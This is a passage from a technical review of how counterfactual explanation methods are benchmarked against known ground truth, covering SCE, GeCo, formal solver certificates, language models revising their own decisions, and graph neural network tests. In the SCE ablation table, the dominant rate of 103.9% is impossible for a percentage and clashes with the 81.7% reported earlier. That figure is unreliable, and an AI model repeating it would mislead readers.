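| Transformer | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Transformer | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Transformer | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 95.1 | 30.9 |

The flip rate is misleading here. DiME flips the transformer's prediction most often, but few of its flips work on the copy, and retraining on its counterfactuals doesn't help at all. ACE flips both classifiers' predictions less often than DiME or FastDiME but is much more useful for repair. SCE leads on both classifiers, though its advantage over ACE is much smaller on the transformer.

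The experimenters knew where the tag was, so they could have computed the share of changed pixels inside it. They instead reported the dominant rate, which depends on first deciding which feature dominates. FastDiME has the best dominant rate on the ResNet-18 (86.6%, against 81.7% for SCE), even though most of its flips fail on the copy.

### Removing one part of SCE at a time

To find out what each part of SCE contributes, Bender and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and repeated the Square experiment:

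| Part removed | Flip rate | Dominant rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 103.9 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Diffusion model | 48.5 | 55.1 | 41.4 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Restoring original pixels | 100.0 | 25.8 | 93.6 | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Smoothed copy | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Avoiding earlier changes | 98.0 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

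Smoothing the classifier matters most, since without it SCE flips only 2% of inputs, about as few as ACE. Bender and colleagues say that the other methods get stuck on plateaus or in local minima. On a plateau, the classifier is so confident that its output hardly changes with the image, so the gradient gives no direction. The smoothed copy of the classifier has a gentle slope in these regions.

The variant that doesn't restore original pixels shows why one good score isn't enough. It flips the decision for every input, and nearly all of its flips work on the copy, but its dominant rate is only 25.8%. Its sparsity of 61.7% is close to the two-thirds that results from changing both brightnesses equally, so it may be turning bright squares on bright backgrounds into dark squares on dark ones. That change flips the decision but hides the fact that the classifier learned the wrong feature.

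Preventing repeated changes adds 88 points to diversity but only 3.5 to gain. On this dataset, then, a second, different counterfactual does little to help repair the classifier.

### Later tests by the same group

Bender and colleagues designed both SCE and the scores on which it outperforms other methods. They matched each part of SCE to a goal and then measured that goal. The non-adversarial rate is the clearest case, because SCE searches for changes that flip the prediction of a trained copy of the classifier, and the rate measures how often changes flip the prediction of another trained copy. Gain is less tied to the method because it depends on accuracy on new images, but it also depends on the group's own retraining procedure.

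The group has since repeated the Square comparison twice. In October 2025, Bender, Delzer and colleagues reported the accuracy after retraining with each method, from which the gain can be calculated. A year later, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reported averages and standard deviations over four random seeds.

| Method | Gain, first paper | Gain, October 2025 | Gain, October 2026 |
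|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0 | 38.8 ± 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0 | 69.1 ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 76 | 66.3 ± 7.4 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 89 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

SCE ranks first each time, with nearly the same gain, but the other methods' results vary so much that the size of its lead is uncertain. ACE's standard deviation is as large as its average, which would happen if it worked well on two seeds and not at all on the other two. On the faces with a tag, ACE nearly matched SCE in October 2025, when retraining with ACE raised accuracy from 51.4% to 79.4%, compared with 79.6% for SCE.

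The low flip rates were more stable. In 2026, SCE flipped both the classifier and its copy in 92.1% of attempts, compared with 8.0% for DiME, 6.9% for FastDiME and 1.2% for ACE. ACE's non-adversarial rate fell from 100% to 58.4%, but a rate based on so few successes might be expected to vary.

The 2026 paper also introduces a faster method, DiDAE, which makes about 48 counterfactuals per second on Square, while SCE takes about 50 seconds for each one. SCE still had the higher gain on Square, 90.6% to 77.0%. On photographs labelled by hair colour, DiDAE had the higher gain, 35.5% to 23.4%, although 96.5% of SCE's attempts flipped both classifiers, compared with 58.9% of DiDAE's. The paper attributes this to SCE often painting masks and textures onto faces, which fool the copy as well as the original. It calls the scores "necessary but not sufficient" and gives more weight to gain and to randomly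 chosen pictures.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) adapts SCE to large pretrained image generators, so that users don't have to train a diffusion model for each dataset. Delzer and Bender compared the retraining procedure with four other ways of repairing a classifier and found it the most consistently effective. Sidney Bender, the first author of the SCE paper, co-wrote all these follow-ups. No outside group seems to have tested SCE yet, though the code is public.

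## Classifiers whose used features can be read off

With Square, the experimenters knew how the images were generated but had to find out what the network had learned from them. Another approach uses real data and a classifier simple enough that anyone can see which features it uses, so the model ground truth is known before the test begins.

### A logistic regression on supercomputer measurements

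In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues worked mostly with recordings from supercomputers. Each sample shows how hundreds of metrics, such as memory allocations per second, varied over time on one machine. The classifier has to identify which program was running or which fault was slowing it down.

Their method builds a counterfactual from real recordings. It picks a training sample of the target class that resembles the input, then copies whole metrics from that sample into the input. The greedy version tries every metric, keeps the swap that raises the target class's probability most, and repeats until the probability passes 0.95. A faster version starts from a random set of swaps, adds or removes one at a time, and finally deletes any swap that has no effect.

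To test it, Ates and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 11 summary statistics of each metric, such as its mean and maximum. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the classifier's absolute weights and so pushes many weights to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until the classifier used fewer than ten metrics. The last column gives the precision expected from choosing metrics at random.

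| Dataset | What the classifier identifies | Metrics | Metrics used | Chance precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPAS | performance fault | 839 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Cori | running program | 819 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Taxonomist | running program | 563 | 8 | 1.4% |
| NATOPS | arm signal | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |

Ates and colleagues compared their method with SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. Both SHAP and LIME rank features by importance instead of producing counterfactuals. For each sample, the researchers therefore kept only as many top-ranked metrics as the greedy search had changed.

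Both versions of the method by Ates and colleagues had perfect precision on all four datasets, as did SHAP. LIME had lower precision on Cori and Taxonomist, so it named some metrics that the classifier ignores. Ates and colleagues suspect that the randomness of LIME's sampling is the cause.

The counterfactual method's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Swapping a metric with zero weight doesn't change the output, so choosing it doesn't help the greedy search, and the faster version removes it at the end. Any method that checks each change against the classifier should pass. The test can identify methods that name unused features, but it can't rank the methods that don't.

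Recall was below 1 for every method, partly because some metrics don't affect a given decision and partly because the explanations were short. Most contained fewer than three metrics, and an explanation with two can't have a recall above 2/5 on HPAS or 2/8 on Taxonomist. A method could raise its recall further only by changing more metrics than it needed to. All the methods name the same number of metrics for a given sample, so recall ranks them exactly as precision does.

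A more useful recall would count only the metrics whose swap would have pushed this sample towards the target class. With two classes, these are easy to find in a logistic regression, because each swap changes the score by the same amount whichever other metrics are swapped.

### Threshold rules on credit data

Knowing which features a classifier uses isn't enough to identify the best counterfactual. Schleich, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, wrote classifiers for which both the used features and the best counterfactual are known. Their data describe 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan by 14 features. Each classifier sets minimum values for one to twelve features and gives the good outcome only to customers who meet them all. For a customer who falls below every minimum, the best counterfactual raises each of those features exactly to its minimum.

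Take the rule with their first three conditions: a largest recent bill of at least 4,320, a latest bill of at least 4,020 and a largest recent payment of at least 3,050. An invented customer has 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000. The best counterfactual raises these figures by 2,320, 2,520 and 2,050. The distance divides each change by the feature's range, adds the results and divides by the number of features. If each range is 50,000, this gives

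$$\frac{1}{14}\cdot\frac{2320+2520+2050}{50000}\approx 0.0098.$$

| Counterfactual | Valid | Precision | Recall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all three to their minimums | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.0098 |
| The same, but raise the largest bill to 9,320 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.0170 |
| Raise all three to their minimums and move up one of five age groups | yes | 3/4 | 1 | 0.0277 |
| Raise only the two bills | no | 1 | 2/3 | 0.0069 |

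The best answer and the one that raises the bill by 5,000 more than necessary have the same precision and recall. Their distances differ, but ranking by distance would also favour the last row, which leaves the decision unchanged.

GeCo, the method under test, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with candidates that change a single feature or group of linked features, keeps the 100 best, combines and alters them, and repeats until the top five all flip the decision and remain the top five for another round. Schleich and colleagues ran it on 100 customers who failed every condition. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual, even when twelve features had to change, and the average distance was close to the optimum but didn't always reach it. Drawing five times as many values in each round narrowed the gap and at most doubled the running time.

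GeCo changed an average of 1.7, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4 features for the rules with one, two, three and four conditions. A valid counterfactual has to change every feature in the rule, so recall was 1. Precision, pooled over all changes, works out at 0.59, 0.69, 0.81 and 0.91. When Schleich and colleagues gave half the weight in the distance to the number of changed features, GeCo changed only the required ones. The choice of distance also affected which features changed for Wachter's law students.

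These classifiers also give the search more help than a real classifier would. For a customer who fails the rule, the output is 0.5 minus the distance to the best counterfactual. GeCo uses this output to rank its candidates, so the ranking reflects how far each one is from that counterfactual. A rule that returned only "good" or "bad" would be a harder test.

Only GeCo was run on these rules, so the results don't show whether it is better than other methods. Schleich and colleagues compared it with four others on a decision tree trained on the same credit data. GeCo changed 1.27 features on average, while the others averaged between 2.98 and 3.97. Three of the four were the team's own versions or adaptations of other people's algorithms.

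*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) compares how well several methods recover known rules. The experiment used 1,000 random classifiers with two, four, six or eight conditions on the credit data. A recovered rule could be exact, contain redundant conditions (low precision), or lack a necessary one (low recall).

Two of the methods used GeCo to check their rules. If GeCo could find a customer who fitted the proposed rule but got the other outcome, the rule lacked a condition. Both methods recovered every rule exactly, which suggests that GeCo's counterfactuals were reliable on these rules, since one missed counterexample could have left a rule incomplete. A version without the GeCo check missed at least one condition in 11% of the eight-condition rules. Of the two older methods, Anchors included all the necessary conditions in only 7.8% of the six-condition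 rules, usually with redundant ones added, and MinSetCover did so in 1.3%.

### Counterfactuals with a proof

Hand-written rules are much simpler than the classifiers people use. For a small trained classifier, a solver can do some of the same work. In their 2026 paper on formal counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the classifier into mathematical constraints and ask a solver whether an input with certain properties exists. The answer covers every possible input, so it is a proof and not an estimate from samples. Their procedure runs as follows:

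1. Allow every feature to change.
2. Go through the features one at a time. Lock each at its old value and ask whether any input still gets a different class. If none does, unlock the feature again. The features left unlocked are the changed set, and the solver supplies their new values.
3. Go through the locked features one at a time and ask whether the new class would survive any value of that feature. If it would, set the feature free.

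The result guarantees that no smaller part of the set of changed features could have flipped the decision, and that the new class holds whatever values the free features take. The earlier classifier outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. For an input with only feature 1 on, switching on feature 2 changes the output to 1 as long as feature 1 stays on, whatever the value of feature 3. Switching on feature 3 also changes it to 1, whatever the values of features 1 and 2.

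The certified set isn't always the smallest one. If all three features are initially off, switching on features 1 and 2 together flips the output and neither does so alone, so the pair qualifies, even though switching on feature 3 would have been enough. The solver can also use any values within the allowed ranges, including combinations that no real case has, so a certified change may be implausible.

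Ignatiev and colleagues compared their certified sets with counterfactuals from three ordinary methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features each. The tree ensembles add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The neural networks had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units. The last two columns cover the inputs on which the ordinary method succeeded.

| Classifier | Method | Valid | Features changed, mean | Certified set, mean | Certified set no larger |
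|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 87% |
| Tree ensemble | Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Tree ensemble | Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Neural network | DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 80% |
| Neural network | Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Neural network | Wachter | 89.4% | 20.1 | 2.0 | 99.7% |

DiCE nearly matches the certified sets and changes fewer features on a fifth of the network predictions. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking, because Wachter's method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. The count also includes every change, however small, and the software they used for Wachter's method starts from a random training example of the target class, which will usually differ from the input in most features.

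The solver can prove that some of the changes in a counterfactual were unnecessary, which a count of changed features can't show. For each counterfactual, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a set of features whose values guarantee the new class. Any changed feature outside this set could return to its old value without affecting the decision. On the tree ensembles, at least one change was unnecessary in 22.6% of DiCE's counterfactuals, 0.7% of Growing Spheres' and 99.2% of Wachter's. In the affected Wachter counterfactuals, half the changes were unnecessary on average.

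These figures are lower bounds because a feature belongs to the guaranteeing set if some value of it could undo the new class, even if its old value would not. They still come close to measuring precision for individual decisions, which the logistic regression test did not measure. Growing Spheres did better than DiCE by this measure, although it changed more features.

The main doubt about all these tests, which Akhavan Rahnama raised, is that the results may not carry over to opaque models such as deep networks. The largest network here had 1,121 parameters, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. A logistic regression responds to each feature at a steady rate, so it has none of the local irregularities that produce adversarial examples on photographs. A method that exploits such irregularities could pass every test on a simple classifier. Results don't even carry over reliably between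 the two small classifiers in the table, since Growing Spheres changed almost three times as many features on the networks as on the tree ensembles.

### Language models on a complete grid

A large model's decision boundary can also be known if the model has few possible inputs. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used this to test the explanations language models give of their own decisions. They made three small prediction tasks with two to four features each and listed every combination of values. The house-price task has 20 floor areas, five numbers of bedrooms, four of bathrooms and four of floors, which makes 1,600 possible houses. The income task has 1,920 inputs and the heart-disease task has 1,936.

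The researchers first had each model classify every input, for example as a house worth more or less than $1.5 million, which gave them a complete map of its decisions. Then, for each input, they asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would change. They used the map to check whether the revision worked and to find the successful revision closest to the original input. The test concerned only the model's own answers, so it didn't matter whether the model was right about house prices.

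Distance is the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range. Excess distance is the distance to the model's revision minus the distance to the nearest revision that changes its answer. Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the model would change its answer at 5,000 square feet, a distance of 0.05. If the model instead proposes 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.59. OpenAI's o3 proposed this house, the largest possible, in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above $1.5 million. If the model uses all four features, the proposal has perfect precision and recall but gives almost no information about where the boundary lies.

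Mayne and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts. One simply asked for a revision, while the other asked for the smallest revision that would work and explained how to measure distance. These are averages over the seven models:

| Task | Prompt | Flip rate | Excess distance | Nearest revision found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any revision | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
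| House price | any revision | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House price | smallest | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any revision | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | smallest | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

The models nearly always crossed the boundary when the prompt didn't ask for the smallest change, but they overshot it by a wide margin. When asked for the smallest change, they usually stopped short of the boundary. The low excess distances under the second prompt overstate how well the models did, because they cover only successful revisions, which tended to start from inputs close to the boundary. The last column is the fairest summary because it counts every input. No model found the nearest revision more than 32% of the time on any task.

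Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times to test whether unstable decisions caused the failed revisions. For Llama 3.3 70B they didn't, as 91.4% of its failed revisions still failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic explains little of the reasoning models' failures, since these models picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time. The written reasoning of one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, may point to the cause. The 30 samples contained no attempt to predict the model's own answer, and often described the decision as if some other model would make it. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised the model's flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

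These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may be out of date. Mayne and colleagues suspected that models would need training to predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers. Both trained models did substantially better than the base model, including on prompts with a planted hint. Finding the smallest edit that changes the answer also requires comparing many possible edits.

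The grid gives certainty about a complex model, but only on a tiny set of inputs. Ten features with ten values each would require ten billion predictions. The map is also less certain for o3 because o3 always answers with some randomness, and a single answer near the boundary may not be its usual one.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. They could measure how close each edit was to the original, but not whether a smaller one would have worked, because nobody can list all the possible inputs for ordinary text. Each doubling in model size raised the share of edits that changed the classification by about 12 percentage points.

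Kalyvas and colleagues used passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label, rather than known relevant features, and computed the share of edits that fell inside these passages. This share measures precision against human judgement, which may differ from what the model uses. When the models had to name the key evidence before editing, precision rose, but the edits flipped the model's decision less often.

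## Graphs with planted structures

Experimenters can test explanations of a neural network on graphs in which they have planted the relevant features. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In the standard tests, experimenters attach copies of a small structure, such as a ring of six nodes, to a larger graph. A node's label depends on its place in such a structure, so the structure's edges are the relevant features.

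A graph neural network classifies nodes or whole graphs by passing information along the edges. Each layer updates a node's list of values by combining it with its neighbours' lists. After three layers, a node's values depend only on the part of the graph within three steps of it. To explain a node's predicted class, a counterfactual method usually deletes edges in this neighbourhood until the class changes. Precision is the share of the deleted edges that lie in the planted structure, and recall is the share of the structure's edges that the method deleted.

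Three datasets are standard for classifying nodes:

| Dataset | Larger graph | Planted structure | Edges in the structure | Average edges in a node's neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | ring of six nodes | 6 | 19 |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 3×3 grid | 12 | 34 |
| BA-Shapes | Barabási–Albert graph | house of five nodes | 6 | 1,106 |

A Barabási–Albert graph is a random graph in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. The house is a square with a triangle as its roof. In the two tree datasets, nodes are labelled only by whether they are in a planted structure. BA-Shapes has four classes, one each for nodes at the top, middle and bottom of a house and one for nodes outside any house. All three datasets also contain some edges added at random.

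### CF-GNNExplainer and its baselines

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, adapted the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues to graphs. The method represents a graph as a table $A$, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. It multiplies $A$, entry by entry, by a second table $P$ of ones and zeros, where a zero deletes the corresponding edge. Because gradient search needs continuous values, the method adjusts a continuous number for each edge and deletes the edge when that number, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. The loss falls when the class changes and rises with each deletion. After 500 rounds, the method returns the smallest set of deletions it found that changed the class.

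Lucic and colleagues compared this with four baselines. The first tries many random sets of edge deletions and keeps the smallest successful set. The second keeps only the node's immediate neighbourhood, and the third deletes exactly that neighbourhood. The fourth deletes the edges that GNNExplainer, an attribution method for graphs, ranks as most important. The table gives this fourth baseline's results for one deleted edge. Lucic and colleagues report "fidelity", the share of predictions that stayed the same, which the table converts to flip rates.

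| Method | Tree-Cycles: flip rate | Accuracy | Tree-Grid: flip rate | Accuracy | BA-Shapes: flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Keep only the immediate neighbourhood | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Delete the immediate neighbourhood | 0.54 | – | 0.39 | – | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Delete GNNExplainer's top edge | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
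| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

CF-GNNExplainer deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, while random deletion removed about 500 on BA-Shapes. It was much more accurate than random deletion on every dataset, although it failed to change the model's prediction for 39% of the nodes on BA-Shapes.

Accuracy is measured only on nodes that the network classifies as part of a structure. By the stated definition, an explanation is correct if every deleted edge lies inside the structure, which means a precision of 1. The reported figures look too high for such a strict rule. On Tree-Grid, random deletion removed nine edges on average but scored 0.77. Nine edges picked at random from 34 would all belong to a 12-edge grid about once in 240,000 attempts. Neighbourhoods vary in size and the baseline had many attempts, but that can hardly account for the difference.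 The published accuracy is probably an average of partial scores, which would make it closer to ordinary precision.

### One edge of a six-node ring

Suppose a network correctly classifies a node in Tree-Cycles as part of a ring, and deleting one of the ring's six edges changes the prediction. The counterfactual deletes one of the six relevant edges and no irrelevant ones, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/6. It is as small as a counterfactual can be, and it is also correct under the generating rule, because the node is no longer in a ring.

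Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, scored explanations by precision, recall and their harmonic mean, $F_1$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Deleting the single edge gives an $F_1$ of 0.29. A method that deleted the whole ring and two tree edges would have a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.86. It would rank far above the minimal answer, although seven of its eight deletions were unnecessary.

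Tan and colleagues wanted explanations that show the whole structure. Their method, CF², looks for a small set of edges that is both necessary, meaning that removing them changes the network's prediction, and sufficient, meaning that keeping only them leaves the prediction the same. A weight in the loss balances the two requirements, and Tan and colleagues set it to favour sufficiency slightly.

Besides BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, they used real molecules from Mutag, a dataset labelled by whether a substance causes mutations. They kept only molecules whose label matched the presence of one chemical group, a benzene ring with NO₂ attached, and treated that group as the planted structure. In the table, "necessary" is the flip rate, the share of explanations whose deletion changes the prediction, and "sufficient" is the share that preserve the prediction by themselves. All figures except the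 number of edges are percentages.

| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Necessary | Sufficient | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | GNNExplainer | 60.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 72.2 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 67.2 | 54.1 | 56.8 | 75.3 | 41.1 | 5.8 |
| BA-Shapes | CF² | 73.2 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 68.2 | 6.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | GNNExplainer | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 100 | 59.7 | 6.0 |
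| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 87.4 | 47.5 | 59.1 | 100 | 31.9 | 3.4 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 84.9 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 100 | 81.9 | 5.8 |
| Mutag, filtered | GNNExplainer | 59.7 | 85.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 15.0 |
| Mutag, filtered | CF-GNNExplainer | 66.1 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 96.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Mutag, filtered | CF² | 65.3 | 88.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 100 | 15.0 |

CF² has the best $F_1$ on all three datasets. On Tree-Cycles, its $F_1$ is higher than CF-GNNExplainer's because it recovers more of the ring. But both methods flip every prediction there, and CF-GNNExplainer does so with fewer deletions and slightly higher precision, so it gives the better counterfactuals. GNNExplainer's precision and recall are equal on the two synthetic datasets because Tan and colleagues gave it the number of edges in the structure, which no user would know for real data.

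Necessity and sufficiency can be calculated without a planted structure, so Tan and colleagues propose the harmonic mean of the two as a substitute for $F_1$ on real data. On each of their three datasets, it ranked the four methods they tested (these three and one called Gem) in the same order as $F_1$ did. With only four methods, two unrelated scores would give the same ranking on a given dataset one time in 24. The scores also agree because sufficiency and recall are both higher for explanations that contain the whole structure. The agreement therefore doesn't show that either score is suitable for counterfactuals.

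A score for minimal counterfactuals can instead treat every smallest successful deletion as a right answer. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, provide a suitable formula, though they designed it for attribution methods. It compares the explanation $C$ with each acceptable answer $R_j$ and keeps the best match:

$$\max_j \frac{|C\cap R_j|}{|C\cup R_j|}.$$

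If each of the ring's six edges is an acceptable answer by itself, deleting one of them scores 1, deleting the whole ring scores 1/6, and deleting the ring and two tree edges scores 1/8. This reverses the ranking by $F_1$.

Recall against the whole structure is a reasonable score for learning which pattern the network recognises, but learning what would change its decision requires the flip rate, precision and a check for unnecessary deletions. The supercomputer study had the same difficulty, since an explanation with two metrics couldn't include all the metrics the classifier used. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction for graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes. Its method does worse than others on measures of sufficiency, which the paper attributes to "optimizing for a different explanation objective".

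### Networks that don't use the planted structure

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected to the whole procedure of training a network on such data and then comparing explanations with the planted structure. The network may predict the labels from evidence other than the planted structure, so the data and model ground truths can differ, as on the Square dataset.

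For example, a graph neural network might recognise the house motif from its square or triangle alone, without using all six edges. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also lists the way synthetic data are generated among the common pitfalls in evaluating explanations of such networks.

Rings are harder still, because a network can find most ring nodes without detecting that the ring closes. The nodes in Tree-Cycles have no informative features, and a standard graph neural network can't tell a closed ring from a long chain, since both look like a series of nodes with two neighbours each. But most nodes in a binary tree have one neighbour or three, so the network can find most ring nodes by counting neighbours. Deleting an edge next to the node being explained changes this count, while deleting one on the far side of the ring may have no effect. An explanation that deletes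 only the adjacent edge would still have a precision of 1, but its recall would be low if measured against all six ring edges, some of which the network barely uses.

Counterfactuals allow a partial check that attribution maps don't. If deleting a single edge flips the prediction, the network's output depends on that edge, whether or not the edge belongs to the planted structure. Low precision therefore doesn't show that the search failed if the flip rate is high and there are no unnecessary deletions.

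A poorly trained network makes the mismatch worse. The networks that Lucic and colleagues explained were at least 87% accurate on test nodes, and those that Tan and colleagues explained were at least 97.8% accurate on the datasets with a known structure. But high accuracy doesn't rule out the mismatch, since a network that only counts neighbours could also be accurate on Tree-Cycles.

### Several right answers and trivial baselines

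Faber and colleagues also pointed out that the data may contain redundant evidence. If either of two structures is enough to determine a node's label, an attribution method that identifies one of them is correct but may be scored against the other. This affects counterfactuals less, because deleting one structure leaves the prediction unchanged and the search has to continue until it has broken both. Counterfactuals have a similar problem, since one structure can be broken in many ways, but the best-match score handles it.

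Experts on these benchmarks disagree about how many explanations are correct for real molecules. Agarwal and colleagues accept a carbon ring with either NH₂ or NO₂ as a valid explanation for Mutag. Tan and colleagues argue that NH₂ has very little influence in this dataset, because it becomes fully active only after biological processing that the underlying studies did not include. A counterfactual that removed NH₂ would therefore be correct only in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark.

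The third complaint is that trivial methods can recover the planted structure. In *GraphFramEx* (2022), personalized PageRank did best on the synthetic benchmarks. This algorithm ranks nodes by how often a random walk would visit them if it kept returning to the node being explained. It doesn't use the neural network, so its success shows that the planted structure is simply whatever lies close to that node.

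A counterfactual also has to flip the prediction, which rules out some trivial methods but not all. Lucic and colleagues found that deleting a node's immediate neighbourhood beats CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes in both flip rate (0.79 against 0.61) and accuracy (0.99 against 0.96), though it deletes 10.6 edges on average instead of 2.4. Nearly all the edges around a house node belong to the house, so any method that deletes nearby edges will score well. An accuracy of 0.96 on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when compared with the chance precision of about 0.5% (6 edges in 1,106).

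The same baseline failed on both tree datasets, where it didn't change the predicted class of any node in a structure. The network can't distinguish between nodes that have no features of their own and have lost all their edges, so it gives them all the same class. On the tree datasets, that class was evidently "in a structure". The training data contained no isolated nodes, so a different network might have given them the other class.

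Faber and colleagues proposed replacement benchmarks, which the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* calls infection, community and saturation. In an infection task, the label is a node's distance from the nearest infected node, so the network almost has to use the path between them. The saturation task tests negative evidence, which is evidence against a class. These tasks make the network more likely to use the intended edges, but they don't solve the problem with recall. If the only path from an infected node has four edges, deleting one of them changes the answer, so a counterfactual explanation can consist of that edge alone and have a recall of 1/4.

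Agarwal and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, that is meant to avoid redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial answers. They used it to test eight explanation methods, none of which generates counterfactuals. *GInX-Eval* (2023) instead checks whether the planted edges are informative to the network, because uninformative edges are a bad standard for judging explanations. It scores the planted structure as it would a method's explanation, and also scores an inverted version that ranks all the other edges first.

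### Results in 2026

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) tested newer methods that can add edges as well as delete them. In its main experiments, the network classifies whole graphs. Each graph in BA-2Motifs contains either a house or a ring of five nodes, and that structure determines the label. BA-4Motifs adds two classes, one with four nodes all joined to each other and one with five.

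Motif proximity measures precision as the share of edits that touch the planted structure. This is more lenient than requiring edits to lie inside the structure. The random baseline tries all combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction changes.

| Method | BA-2Motifs: flip rate | Edits | Share touching the structure | BA-4Motifs: flip rate | Edits | Share touching the structure |
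|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 4.3 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| CF² | 0.79 | 5.1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 6.8 | 0.97 |
| D4Explainer | 0.88 | 36.7 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 5.8 | 0.42 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| GIST | 0.57 | 29.6 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 31.1 | 0.30 |

On BA-2Motifs, no specialised method beat the random search on any of these three measures, so the objection that a trivial baseline can do at least as well clearly applies to small synthetic graphs. The random search is too slow for large graphs, though, and it flipped the model's prediction for only 44% to 65% of the real graphs, partly because it ran out of time.

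The random search also shows that the network's decisions depend on more than the planted structure. The search needed one edit per graph, so a share of 0.60 means that a single edit outside the structure flipped the prediction in about 40% of the graphs. The search stops at its first success, so an edit to the structure might also have worked in these graphs, but a network that used only the structure would not have changed its predictions after edits elsewhere.

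BA-2Motifs has an exact correct counterfactual, which the published scores don't use. Graphs in one class contain a ring of five nodes, and graphs in the other contain a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. Adding or deleting that edge therefore converts one class into the other. *GCFX* (2026) says that no graph datasets come with labelled counterfactuals, but on this one a program could check for the correct edit directly.

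Comparing the results with the exact answer also shows errors that the flip rate does not measure. CF² can only delete edges, which never turns a ring into a house. The average numbers of nodes and edges imply that the rest of each graph contains no loops, and therefore no other house. If the classes are equally common and the classifier is accurate, CF² can be correct on at most half the graphs. It flipped 79%, so at least 29 of every 79 flips produced a graph that the generating rule would not assign to the target class.

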